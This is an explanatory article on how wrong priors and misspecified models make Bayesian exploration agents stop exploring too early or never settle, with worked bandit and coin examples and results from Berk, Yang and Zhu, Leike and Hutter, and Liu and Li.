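# How wrong priors and wrong models make Bayesian exploration stop too early or never stop

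## What is the value of information, and when does it tell an agent to stop exploring?

Bayesian exploration is a method for deciding how long to investigate unfamiliar options before settling on one. An agent (a person, firm or program that chooses actions) states its beliefs as probabilities and uses them to calculate how much it can expect further information to improve its choice. It explores while that expected gain exceeds what it must give up to get the information, and then it stops. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists have used the idea for problems such as which of two treatments to give the next patient in a trial, or what price a shop should charge when it doesn't know the demand for its goods. Whether the agent stops at the right time depends on how good its probabilities are.

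### The Bayesian agent

A Bayesian agent starts with a *hypothesis class*, the set of models of the world to which it gives nonzero probability, and a *prior*, the probabilities it gives them before seeing any data. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the observed data, which depends partly on its assumptions about noise. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood and rescales the products to sum to one. The result is the *posterior*, which serves as the prior for the next observation. A hypothesis that starts at exactly zero stays there whatever the data, because zero times any likelihood is zero.

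Much of the theory uses a simple test case called the *bandit*, named after the slot machine. The agent repeatedly chooses among several actions, or arms, and sees only the reward of the arm it chose. Each pull therefore gives the agent both a reward and information. The usual measure of performance is *regret*, the reward lost by not taking the best action throughout. Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis, in *A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy*, distinguish regret, which is measured for one actual state of the world, from Bayes risk, which averages regret over all the states the prior allows, weighted by their prior probabilities.

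*Thompson sampling*, a popular rule for bandits introduced by Thompson in 1933, does not calculate the value of information. It draws one hypothesis from the posterior and takes the action that is best under it. The agent therefore takes each action with the probability it assigns to that action being best, and explores less as the posterior narrows. *Bayesian Q-learning* (Dearden, Friedman and Russell, 1998) uses the same rule under the name Q-value sampling and points out a weakness. The agent is equally likely to choose an action with a 60 per cent chance of beating its rival whether that action might win by a little or by a lot.

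### Putting a price on information

In 1966, the operations researcher Ronald Howard proposed a way to measure the value of information. He imagined a clairvoyant who would reveal the truth before the decision, and asked how much the decision maker should be willing to pay to hear it. The essay *On the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff and Identifying Epistemic Actions in POMDPs* sets out his definition of the *expected value of perfect information*, which is the expected reward of choosing after hearing the truth minus the expected reward of choosing now. This value is never negative, because the agent can always ignore what it hears. According to *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming*, no survey or other investigation is worth more than this amount.

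Dearden and colleagues applied the definition to agents that learn by trial and error. Learning an action's true value helps only if it changes the agent's choice, either because an action that looked inferior turns out to beat the current favourite or because the favourite turns out to be worse than the runner-up. The gain is the difference in value between the new choice and the old one, or zero if the choice stays the same. Averaging this gain over the agent's beliefs gives the value of perfect information about that action. Their agent adds this value to the action's expected reward and takes the action with the highest total, so it explores when the value of information exceeds the reward it must give up. Once it is confident about all its options, the value of information is close to zero for each, and it takes the action that looks best. In their experiments, this rule did better than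 every other exploration strategy they tried.

The smallest useful case has two options. A safe option pays 0 for certain. A risky option pays some unknown average amount, and the agent's beliefs about that average form a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation s. If it acts now, the agent can expect the larger of m and 0. If it knew the true average, it would get the larger of that and 0. The expected difference between the two works out as

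value = s[φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))], with z = |m|/s,

where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z. The quantity z counts how many standard deviations lie between the agent's best guess and the point at which its decision would flip. When z is 0 the agent is indifferent between the options and the value is about 0.4s. Beyond z = 2 or so the value collapses, because the tail of a bell curve thins out faster than exponentially. The same number has a second reading, which will be useful below: it is the loss that the agent expects from acting on its present beliefs, that is, the chance of choosing wrongly times the average size of the mistake.

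Real observations are noisy, so one more is worth less than the clairvoyant's answer. The same formula gives its value if s is replaced, including in z, by how far the agent expects its best guess to move. For normal noise with variance σ², this is s²/√(s² + σ²).

Information can also be measured without reference to any decision. Lindley's 1956 paper *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* built on Shannon's theory of communication to define what is now the standard measure, *expected information gain*, which is the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty from an observation, in nats or bits. Lindley meant it for experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Howard thought this a serious defect for anyone who has to make a decision, because two equally uncertain quantities can have very different economic consequences.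 In the two-option case, the information gain from the next observation is ½ ln(1 + s²/σ²). This formula includes neither m nor the payoff of the safe option, so the gain is the same whether the two options look almost equally good or one looks far better.

### An agent whose curiosity ends

Now suppose the agent's model is right. The risky option's true mean payoff is 0.5, with noise of variance 1. The agent models the noise correctly and starts from a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. After n observations, its posterior standard deviation is 1/√(n + 1), and its posterior mean is, on average, 0.5n/(n + 1). The table uses that average as the posterior mean and treats the observations as test draws the agent can buy before making a single choice.

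| Observations | m | s | Value of perfect information | Value of one more observation | Information gain from one more (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.066 | 0.004 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0.444 | 0.333 | 0.014 | 0.0000003 | 0.053 |
| 24 | 0.48 | 0.2 | 0.0005 | effectively 0 | 0.020 |
| 99 | 0.495 | 0.1 | 0.000000007 | effectively 0 | 0.005 |

Before any data, perfect information is worth about 0.40, which is most of the risky option's true payoff. It is worth 0.014 after 8 observations and less than 0.00000001 after 99. Unless observations cost almost nothing, the agent will stop well before the ninety-ninth. It stops at *satiation*, the point at which the value of information falls below its cost. Raising the stakes does not delay this point much. If the agent has to make the same choice a thousand times, every value in the fourth column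 grows a thousandfold, but perfect information after 99 observations is still worth only 0.000007.

Satiation makes such an agent appealing because nobody has to set a timetable or an exploration rate by hand. The agent explores for the sake of its task and stops exploring when further knowledge would no longer change what it does. Expected information gain, by contrast, shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, so its running total grows without limit, and an agent that pursued information for its own sake would have a little more to gain at every step.

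An agent that uses only the column for one more observation can stop too early. After 8 observations, a single further draw is worth 0.0000003, because one draw is very unlikely to push the best guess of 0.44 below zero. A hundred further draws are worth 0.012, or about four hundred times as much per draw. If each draw takes 0.00005 off the agent's payoff, an agent that looks one observation ahead would stop, even though a hundred draws would gain it 0.012 and lose it only 0.005. The best-known rule of this kind is the knowledge gradient. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (2018) notes that it has no performance guarantees, and *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* (2020) lists it with the greedy rule (always take the arm that looks best) among those that may never finish learning. Looking only one observation ahead can make an agent stop too early even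 when its prior and model are sound.

### Stopping for good on the worse arm

The table shows the average course of learning, and individual runs vary around it. After 8 observations, about 8 per cent of agents in this example would have a posterior mean below zero and would wrongly favour the safe option. Most of them would be close to indifferent, so information would still be valuable enough to give them reason to keep testing. Some would stop, and this can happen even to an agent that calculates the optimal policy exactly.

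Economists encountered this problem in pricing. Rothschild (1974) studied a monopolist that does not know the demand for its product, and showed that it may settle on the wrong price forever even if it experiments optimally. According to *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, the monopolist's situation often amounts to a two-armed bandit whose arms are prices. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, gave a simple proof that generalises Rothschild's result to bandits with many arms and discounting, which means that a reward counts for less the later it comes. Banks and Sundaram had shown in 1992, according to *Bandit problems with infinitely many arms*, that under discounting, whenever the optimal strategy selects an arm, there is some chance that it will select that arm from then on.

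Suppose the agent in the two-option example plays forever, with each round counting 0.9 times as much as the one before, and has no test draws, so it can learn about the risky arm only by pulling it. If the first pull gives a reward of about −1.27, the posterior mean drops to −0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.71. Pulling again would mean giving up 0.64 in expected reward in the present round. At best, that pull would give the agent perfect knowledge in every later round, which is worth 0.071 a round by the formula. All later rounds together count for nine times the present one, so the most the agent could gain is 0.64, the same amount it would give up.

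If the first payoff is below this break-even point, a second pull would not be worthwhile even if it gave the agent perfect knowledge, so the agent takes the safe arm. The safe arm teaches it nothing, so its beliefs don't change and it takes the safe arm in every later round. With a true mean of 0.5, about 4 per cent of agents stop for good after their first pull. The real figure is somewhat higher because a second pull does not give perfect knowledge, and still more agents give up later.

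Mersereau and colleagues prove this for the same setup, in which one arm has a known reward and the others have normally distributed rewards. For some payoffs, the optimal policy has a positive probability of settling permanently on the known arm even though another arm is better. This result depends on the known arm being uninformative. If every arm's reward reveals something about the single unknown quantity in their model, beliefs converge to the truth under any policy, and the optimal policy eventually settles on the best arm. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, found a similar division in a broad class of control problems. The agent's beliefs always converge, but not always to the true value, and learning everything is optimal only in some cases.

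Discounting future rewards also affects whether an agent learns completely. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), a survey of work from several disciplines, notes that the result of Brezzi and Lai holds only with discounting, and cites a proof by Kelly (1981) that the undiscounted form of the same rule learns completely. Two-armed bandits are very simple, however. For agents that must consider a sufficiently wide class of environments, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) restates a theorem by Orseau (2013) that no Bayes-optimal policy is asymptotically optimal. This means that in some environment of the class, the agent never comes to act as well as it could.

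The retired agent is rational, even though it may have given up the better arm for ever. At the break-even posterior it gives an 18 per cent probability to the risky arm being the better one. If its prior is correct, then 18 per cent of all the agents that ever reach that posterior give up a better arm. The calculation already weighs their losses against what the other 82 per cent gain by stopping, and a policy of always trying a few more times would do worse on average.

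### Whose expectations?

That verdict holds only "if its prior is correct", because every expectation in the formula comes from the agent's own beliefs. Dearden and colleagues define the value of information as the expected gain "given our prior beliefs". The formula's only inputs are m and s, so it does not use the true average of 0.5. In the normal model, s equals 1/√(n + 1) even if the observations fit the model badly, because it depends only on the number of observations and the assumed noise. If the payoffs had a variance of 25 instead of the assumed 1, the agent would still arrive at s = 0.1 after 99 draws, when the correct margin of error was about 0.5, and it would satiate as early as if the variance were 1.

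The bandit survey raises the same objection to Bayesian measures of performance in general. These measures assume that observations occur with the probabilities the agent's beliefs give them, whereas anyone running a trial wants to know the result under the true success rates. A "Bayes-optimal" design is best on average over the prior, but it may not be best under the true rates. In the survey's exact computations, the Bayes-optimal design had the lowest average regret in three of four scenarios, but a different design beat it where the two arms succeeded 10 and 30 per cent of the time.

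An agent's beliefs can be wrong in two ways. In *prior misspecification*, the true model is in the hypothesis class but starts with far too little probability. For example, an agent may be almost certain that the risky arm pays −1 when it actually pays 0.5. Data can correct this error if the agent keeps collecting them. In *model misspecification*, no hypothesis in the class matches the process that generates the data. For example, the payoff may drift from month to month while every hypothesis in the class has a fixed payoff. More data cannot raise the probability of the true model because the prior gives it none, and predicting what the posterior does instead requires a separate theory.

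Model misspecification is not unusual. Dearden and colleagues treat the agent's beliefs about different actions as independent, but say this assumption is likely to fail in problems with several states because the observations can be strongly correlated. Terminology also varies between fields. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, describe an agent whose "prior belief is misspecified", by which they mean that the prior excludes the truth, which is model misspecification.

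The agent can therefore stop too early or fail to stop. *Premature satiation* is satiation while a better action exists that would have been worth the further exploration needed to find it. *Failure to satiate* is a calculated value of information that stays high although further data will not improve the agent's decisions. A wrong prior mostly leads to a risk of premature satiation, while a wrong model can cause either error. Agents with a correct prior sometimes satiate prematurely, as the unlucky ones above did, but only about as often as their own probabilities imply. A misspecified agent, by contrast, may put its chance of error at one in a thousand and be wrong every time. Recalculating the value of information will not reveal the problem, because the calculation uses the same beliefs. A remedy has to change those beliefs, for example by making data count for less in each update (a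 *tempered posterior*), or test them against something outside the calculation.

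## What does a Bayesian agent come to believe when the true model is not on its list?

A Bayesian agent whose hypothesis class omits the true model usually still becomes certain of whichever hypothesis in the class predicts the data best, even if it predicts them poorly. The theory is simplest for passive learning, in which the agent's actions don't affect the data, as when someone watches a stranger toss a coin.

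### The closest model

Suppose the class contains two hypotheses, A and B. Each new observation multiplies the odds of A against B by the ratio of the probabilities that A and B gave it. On a logarithmic scale the multiplication becomes addition, so each observation moves the log-odds up or down by one step. If the observations are independent draws from a fixed process, the average step approaches its expected value, and after n observations

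log-odds of A against B ≈ starting log-odds + n[D(B) − D(A)].

D(A) is the *KL divergence* between the true process and A. It is the logarithm of the ratio of each observation's true probability to its probability under A, averaged over the data that the true process generates. It is zero if A matches the process exactly and positive otherwise. If D(A) is even slightly smaller than D(B), the second term grows without limit and eventually outweighs the starting log-odds.

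*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) gives an example in which a signal takes the value a two-thirds of the time, but the agent considers only the hypotheses that it does so 80 per cent of the time (A) or 50 per cent of the time (B). The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution is 0.049 nats for A and 0.057 for B, so the agent eventually becomes certain of A. Each observation moves the log-odds towards A by 0.008 on average, but a single observation moves them by at least 0.47 in one direction or the other, so chance dominates for thousands of observations. After 100,000 observations, the expected log-odds are about 790 and the typical chance variation is about 207.

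Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a set that Berk called the asymptotic carrier. Liang states the theorem for the special case of a finite hypothesis class and independent draws from one fixed distribution. The set then consists of the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth among those with positive prior probability, and its posterior probability goes to one. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, also assume that every hypothesis gives positive probability to every possible observation, so no observation can rule out the agent's whole list outright.

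The result needs more technical conditions when the hypotheses form a continuous range. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) gives a version that also covers data that depend on the agent's actions. It requires a closed and bounded set of parameters, probabilities that vary continuously with the parameter, a limit on how large the log-ratio of true to modelled probabilities can get, and a prior that gives some probability to every open region. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends the result to models with infinitely many parameters.

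None of these conditions requires any hypothesis to fit well. If a single hypothesis has the smallest divergence, it is the *closest model*, which the literature calls pseudo-true. When the truth is in the class, its divergence is zero, so the posterior concentrates on it, which is why a passive learner recovers from a bad prior. When the truth is missing, the posterior concentrates on the closest model instead, and nothing in the updating formula shows that the truth is missing.

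The "closest" hypothesis is the one that predicts best, but it can lead to worse decisions than another hypothesis on the list. Suppose a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the agent's two hypotheses are 99 and 78 per cent. The first is numerically nearer to 90, but it gives tails a probability of only 1 per cent, so each tail counts heavily against it. Its divergence from the truth is 0.144 nats, against 0.050 for the second, so the agent becomes certain of 78 per cent. If the agent is then offered a ticket that costs 0.85 and pays 1 on heads, it values the ticket at 0.78 and turns it down, although the ticket is worth 0.90. Had it believed the 99 per cent hypothesis, it would have bought the ticket.

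### A fair coin and two biased hypotheses

Two hypotheses can also be equally close to the truth. Suppose the coin is fair, but the agent considers only a 0.4 and a 0.6 chance of heads and starts with equal odds. Each head adds ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, to the log-odds in favour of the 0.6 hypothesis, and each tail subtracts the same amount. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the log-odds follow a random walk with no drift, and their typical size after n flips is 0.405√n. After 100 flips this is about 4, or roughly 98 per cent certainty in one of two false hypotheses.

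The agent becomes more certain as it sees more data. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, calculated how often an agent in this position is still undecided, meaning it gives each hypothesis a probability between 1 and 99 per cent.

| Flips | Typical size of the log-odds | Runs in which the agent is still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13 | 27.2% |
| 10,000 | 41 | 8.8% |
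| 100,000 | 128 | 2.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 405 | 0.9% |

Chance determines which hypothesis the agent favours. Giordano (2025), in *Bayesian plug–in estimators and model selection*, explains this through the factor n in the log-odds. If the observed frequency of heads were exactly one half, the agent would stay at even odds. The actual frequency differs from one half by an amount that shrinks like 1/√n, and multiplying this difference by n gives log-odds that grow like √n.

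The agent also never settles permanently on one hypothesis. A random walk without drift returns to zero infinitely often, so the favoured hypothesis changes infinitely often. This fits Berk's finding that the posterior need not converge when the carrier has more than one point. The changes do little to help the agent, because they come in clusters separated by long stretches of near-certainty. In a fifth of very long runs, one hypothesis leads for more than 97 per cent of the time.

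Suppose one run of 1,000 flips gives 516 heads and 484 tails, an unremarkable result for a fair coin. The agent then favors 0.6 over 0.4 by more than 400,000 to 1, yet a fair coin was about a million times more likely than a 0.6 coin to produce this sequence. The flips are strong evidence against both hypotheses, but the agent can't use that evidence because a posterior only compares the hypotheses in the class with each other.

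The agent also calculates the value of information using only the models on its list, so this value can fall even as its decisions get worse. Suppose it may bet on the next flip of a fair coin, winning 1 for a correct call and losing 1 for a wrong one, with a fee of 0.05 per bet. It should never bet. Before any flips it declines, and it values perfect information at 0.15 because it thinks that learning whether the probability of heads is 0.4 or 0.6 would let it bet on the right side. After 100 flips, when it is 98 per cent certain of one of these values, it bets and expects to win 0.14 a round. It actually loses 0.05 a round on average, yet it now values perfect information at only 0.007, about 95 per cent less than before.

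If the coin is slightly biased, the agent's beliefs stop wandering but are still wrong. When the true chance of heads is 0.52, the log-odds in favour of 0.6 drift upwards by 0.016 per flip. After 10,000 flips the expected log-odds are about 162, with chance variation of about 41, so the agent is practically certain that the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, even though only about 52 per cent of the flips have been heads. It keeps betting on heads, which now loses 0.01 a round on average. Liang describes an extreme case where every flip is heads. The agent becomes more and more certain of its heads-biased hypothesis, and therefore that future flips will include the share of tails this hypothesis predicts, although it has never seen tails.

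### Certainty about evolutionary trees

Biologists have met this problem in real data. They use Bayesian methods to work out from DNA how species are related, treating each possible family tree as a hypothesis, and the posterior probabilities are often suspiciously high. According to Yang and Zhu, the first such calculation used only 739 DNA positions from five great apes, yet it gave one tree a probability of 0.9999. Since then, researchers have obtained conflicting trees, each with very high probability, from the same data by making different assumptions about how DNA evolves.

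Yang and Zhu suspected that the trees were behaving like the two biased coins, so they simulated DNA from a "star" tree, in which four species branch from a single point and no two are more closely related than any others. Some positions in the DNA evolved faster than others, but the analysis assumed the same rate everywhere. The agent's list contained the three trees that pair off the species, all equally wrong. The simulations confirmed the theory's prediction that one tree gets nearly all the probability in any large dataset, and that each of the three wins in a third of such datasets.

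An exact tie is rare in practice, so the more relevant case is one in which the right answer is on the list but the rest of the model is wrong. Yang and Zhu simulated data from a tree in which a very short branch separated two pairs of more closely related species, and again assumed equal rates in the analysis. The true tree was then the least wrong hypothesis, and its probability would approach 1 with unlimited data. With 10,000 positions, however, the analysis gave the true tree a probability below 1 per cent in 25.0 per cent of datasets, and gave a wrong tree a probability above 99 per cent in 16.6 per cent. Such misplaced confidence occurred over a range wider than 1,000 to 100,000 positions.

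Their coin example has the same zone. The coin is fair, but the agent considers only two probabilities of heads, 0.42 and 0.6. It must eventually settle on 0.42, which is closer to the truth. After 1,000 flips, however, it is more than 99 per cent sure of 0.6 in 14.8 per cent of runs, and this error occurs in more than 1 per cent of runs at every number of flips from 36 to 11,611. This happens only when the hypotheses err in opposite directions. If they are 0.4 and 0.42, the agent simply settles on 0.42.

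Yang and Zhu acknowledge the view that the polarised probabilities follow correctly from a "user error", the omission of the true model from the list. Adding a fair coin to the list would fix the problem in the example. But they answer that models in real data analysis are never exactly true, and that extreme sensitivity to the assumed model is undesirable in a method. Autzen (2017), in *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*, goes further and proposes that the agent's probability for each of two equally wrong models should approach one half, or at least should not become extreme.

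Giordano points out that the multiplication by n that turns chance differences into certainty also lets an agent detect a very small real advantage of one model over another. A method that stayed at one half when the differences were due to chance would lose some of this ability to detect real ones. Giordano is unsure whether the paradox needs resolving at all. But the overconfidence harms an agent that uses its posterior to decide when to stop exploring, regardless of who is to blame for it.

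Bervoets and colleagues (revised October 2025) show that an agent can predict better than a Bayesian by learning more slowly. After each observation, their agent moves only a fraction of the way from its old belief to the Bayesian one, and the fraction shrinks as data accumulate, for example as 1/n. They prove that the agent's predictions converge to those of the best *mixture* of its hypotheses, whereas a Bayesian's converge to those of the best single hypothesis. With the 0.52 coin, the slower agent would end up 60 per cent confident in 0.6 and 40 per cent confident in 0.4, which together predict heads 52 per cent of the time. It would correctly refuse the bet above, but it would go on valuing perfect information at 0.15 for ever, because it would still think that one of its two hypotheses was true. If the true chance of heads were 0.7, the agent could not learn to predict it accurately,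 because no mixture of 0.4 and 0.6 exceeds 0.6.

### How fast the posterior narrows

In the coin example, the agent is sure of something false. An agent can also be far too sure while its beliefs are still approaching the right answer.

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem applies when the model is correct and smooth. With enough data, the posterior for a parameter is then close to a bell curve, and an interval that contains 95 per cent of the posterior probability contains the true value in about 95 per cent of repeated datasets. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, showed that when the model is wrong, the posterior is still close to a bell curve and its centre still approaches the closest model, but its width is generally incorrect.

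For a single parameter, two quantities determine the widths. V is the curvature of the KL divergence at the closest model, or how quickly the fit worsens as the parameter moves away. J is the variance, under the true process, of the slope of the log-likelihood for one observation, or how much single observations disagree about which way to move the parameter. Then

variance of the posterior ≈ 1/(nV),

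variance of the estimate across datasets ≈ J/(nV²).

The two formulas agree when the model is correct, because J then equals V, but they can differ by any factor when the model is wrong. Statisticians call the second formula the sandwich covariance because, with several parameters, the matrix J sits between two copies of the inverse of V. Bayes' rule uses only the first formula, so the posterior narrows at the rate that would be right if the model were correct.

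The simplest case is an agent that estimates an average from noisy observations. It assumes that the noise has a standard deviation of 1, but the true value is 3, so V is 1 and J is 9. After 100 observations, the agent's 95 per cent interval extends 0.196 either side of its estimate, but the estimate typically misses the true average by 0.3. The interval contains the true average only about 49 per cent of the time. More data do not improve this figure, because the interval and the typical error shrink at the same rate. After a million observations, the interval is a hundred times narrower and still misses the true average about half the time. If the actual noise is smaller than the agent assumes, the interval is too wide. Kleijn and van der Vaart note that when the model is wrong, the interval's coverage can come arbitrarily close to 0 or to 1.

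A posterior that is too narrow also makes the agent overconfident about yes-or-no questions. Yang and Zhu consider an accurate weighing balance and an agent that believes it must be biased to the left or to the right. If the agent assumes the correct measurement noise, it becomes more than 99 per cent sure of one direction in 2 per cent of large datasets. If the actual noise is three times what the agent assumes, their formula gives a share of 44 per cent.

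The same kind of question arises in the earlier choice between a safe option worth 0 and a risky one worth 0.5 on average, where the agent must judge whether the risky option's average is above zero. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3 but agents assume it is 1, about 7 per cent of them have a posterior mean below −0.4 after 24 observations, at least two posterior standard deviations below zero. These agents give the risky option at most a 2.3 per cent chance of being better and value perfect information at less than 0.002. If the standard deviation really were 1, only about four agents in a million would have a posterior mean this low.

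A passive learner eventually corrects this mistake. The closest model has the right average, so the estimate reaches 0.5 as data keep arriving. An agent that has to give up reward for each observation would stop at this point and keep the safe option. The agent with the fair coin would stay wrong however much free data it received. In both cases the posterior is narrow and the value of information is close to zero. The same would be true of an agent with a correct model, so neither is evidence that the agent is right.

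## How can a bad prior end exploration before it begins?

A passive learner recovers from a bad prior because its data keep arriving, but an agent that must give something up to get data may never collect the data that would correct its prior. If the prior makes an option look bad enough, the agent expects to lose more by trying it than it would gain from the information, so it stops exploring before its first observation.

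### A prior that is too narrow

Suppose a safe option gives a reward of 0 and a risky one actually gives +1 a round, but the agent's prior for the risky reward is a bell curve centred on −1. A single try would reveal the true reward exactly. The agent expects to lose 1 on that try and to gain the value of perfect information in every later round. If the prior's standard deviation is 1, that value is 0.083 a round by the formula given earlier, so a try is worthwhile if more than about 12 rounds remain. If the standard deviation is 0.25, the value is only 0.0000018 a round, and a try is worthwhile only if more than about 560,000 rounds remain.

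| Prior standard deviation | Probability the agent gives to the risky option being better | Value of perfect information per round | Later rounds needed to justify a try | Forced observations needed to change its mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 12 | more than 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.0042 | 236 | more than 4 |
| 0.33 | 0.13% | 0.00013 | 7,850 | more than 9 |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.0000018 | 560,000 | more than 16 |
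| 0.2 | 0.00003% | 0.00000001 | 94 million | more than 25 |

The last column shows how many observations averaging +1 the agent would need before it preferred the risky option, in a noisier version of the problem where someone makes it try that option and each observation has noise of variance 1. Making the prior five times narrower raises this number from 1 to 25, but the horizon needed to justify the first try grows from 12 rounds to 94 million. An agent can therefore never have a reason to try the risky option, even though 26 such observations would change its mind.

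With 1,000 rounds to play and a prior standard deviation of 0.25, the agent calculates that it will lose a total reward of 0.0018 by never trying the risky option, but it actually loses 1,000. It cannot detect this error, because the safe option yields 0 every time, as expected. Tempering the posterior would not help, since the agent has no data on the risky option.

Discounting can keep even the agent with the widest prior in the table, a standard deviation of 1, from exploring. With the earlier discount of 0.9 a round, this agent values the information at nine times 0.083, or 0.75. That is less than the 1 it would have to give up, so it never explores.

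Thompson sampling does better here because it never completely rules out the risky option. With a standard deviation of 0.25, it tries that option about once in 32,000 rounds, and one try is enough. An agent that uses the value of information either tries it in the first round, if enough rounds remain, or never tries it.

### The dogmatic prior

In the example above, an undiscounted agent would try the risky option if it had enough rounds left. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed a prior for which no horizon is long enough. They built it for AIXI, a theoretical Bayesian agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI takes the actions with the highest expected discounted reward, and its hypothesis class contains roughly every environment that a computer program could simulate. Its prior is *universal*, meaning that it gives some probability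 to every environment in this class, including the true one if the world is computable. There are many universal priors, and choosing one corresponds to choosing a programming language, or universal Turing machine.

The construction takes any computable policy, such as "always pull arm 1", and any ordinary universal prior, then adds one special environment. While the agent follows the policy, this environment produces observations with exactly the probabilities the ordinary prior predicts. After the first deviation, it gives zero reward for ever, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell. The new prior gives the special environment a weight of ½ and the ordinary prior a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number. If ε is 0.01, the odds in favour of the special environment are 100 to 1.

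These odds never change while the agent follows the policy, because the special environment and the ordinary prior give the same probability to everything it sees. Each observation multiplies both weights by the same number, so after a million rounds the posterior probability of hell is still about 99 per cent. The agent would have to deviate to get any evidence about what happens after a deviation.

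Suppose rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is its discounted average reward. Deviating from the policy has value 0 in the special environment and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value to the agent is less than 0.01. The value of following the policy is its expected value under the ordinary prior. As long as this is more than 0.01, following the policy is the only optimal action.

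Suppose arm 1 pays 0.3 a round and arm 2 would pay 0.9. The agent still pulls arm 1 forever. A longer horizon doesn't help, because the imagined punishment lasts as long as the possible benefit. Yet if the agent pulled arm 2 once and received any reward, the probability it assigns to the special environment would drop to zero, because that environment rules out such a reward.

Leike and Hutter conclude that a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI stuck on any arm that gives more than a trivial reward. In a task that rewards correct predictions of the next bit, such a prior can make AIXI stick to a policy that gets one bit in three right, which is worse than guessing. AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy still converges to the true value, so its beliefs about the path it follows can be accurate, and checking its predictions against its experience would reveal no fault.

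"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" shows that whether AIXI is the most intelligent agent depends on the prior. Legg and Hutter proposed a formal measure of intelligence in 2007 that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest score if it uses the same prior as the measure. If it uses a suitable dogmatic prior instead, its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible.

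It is hard to find a rule that excludes this prior, even if nobody would choose it and Leike and Hutter themselves call it unnatural. Every environment keeps at least 1/200 of its ordinary weight when ε is 0.01, and for a passive predictor of a computable sequence, switching from one universal prior to another adds only a bounded number of errors. Requiring that programs for the ordinary Turing machine need only a short translation to run on the new one would not exclude the prior either, because 7 extra bits are enough. Such a rule also assumes that someone has already picked a good reference machine.

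The result also covers other Bayesian agents whose hypothesis class includes environments with such irreversible punishments. It does not apply if the agent's effective horizon grows without limit and the class contains only ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. In that case, a Bayes-optimal agent eventually performs as well as possible. In the wider class of all computable environments, it needs some reason to explore other than the value of information.

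### How regret grows as the truth becomes less likely

*On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) shows how the bound on Thompson sampling's regret grows when the prior gives the truth too little probability. The paper studies a problem with two arms and two hypotheses, one of which is true and has prior probability p, and assumes that no single observation can change the odds between the hypotheses by more than a fixed factor. Over T rounds, regret is at most proportional to √(T/p) when p is small and to √((1 − p)T) when p is close to 1. Ignoring constants, when T is 10,000 these bounds are 1,000 for p = 0.01 and 10 for p = 0.99.

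Both rates are provably the best possible. For small p, the proof uses a safe arm and a risky one. The safe arm succeeds half the time under both hypotheses, so the agent learns nothing from pulling it. The risky arm's success rate is ½ + Δ under the true hypothesis and ½ − Δ under the false one. At first the agent pulls the risky arm with probability p, so it can expect only about pT informative observations in T rounds. It needs about 1/Δ² of them to tell the hypotheses apart. If Δ is about 1/√(pT), the agent has barely enough observations even by the end. It therefore loses Δ in most rounds, for a total loss of about TΔ = √(T/p).

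With T = 10,000 and p = 0.01, the risky arm in the construction succeeds 53.5 per cent of the time, and an agent that never pulled it would have a regret of 354. The theorem guarantees only that regret is at least about 4, because its constant is very small. It shows how fast regret grows as p shrinks, but gives little information about how large regret is in a particular problem.

Liu and Li prove that the inverse of the truth's posterior probability is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next observation equals its current value. It follows that the chance that the truth's posterior probability ever falls to a tenth of its starting value is at most one in ten. In the two-arm problem, this probability eventually passes any level short of certainty. A bad prior therefore doesn't stop a Thompson sampler for good, but it can delay it for longer than the task lasts.

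A small p is not always harmful. A prior spread evenly over a million hypotheses gives the true one a probability of only one in a million, but many of the others may share its best action, in which case the agent still tries that action often. Liu and Li do not assume that hypotheses resemble each other in this way, and they note that their lower bounds are consistent with the good results others have proved for diffuse priors. A prior can do harm when it gives little probability to the best action being best.

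### Small errors in the prior

A seemingly more reassuring result comes from Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*. They consider an agent that faces many separate tasks, such as recommending articles to one new visitor after another. Nature draws each task from a true prior, while the agent uses a different one. The *total-variation distance* between the two, ε, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If a task has H rounds and the mean rewards of the arms span a range of at most B, Thompson sampling with the wrong prior earns at most

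2H²Bε

less per task, on average, than Thompson sampling with the true prior.

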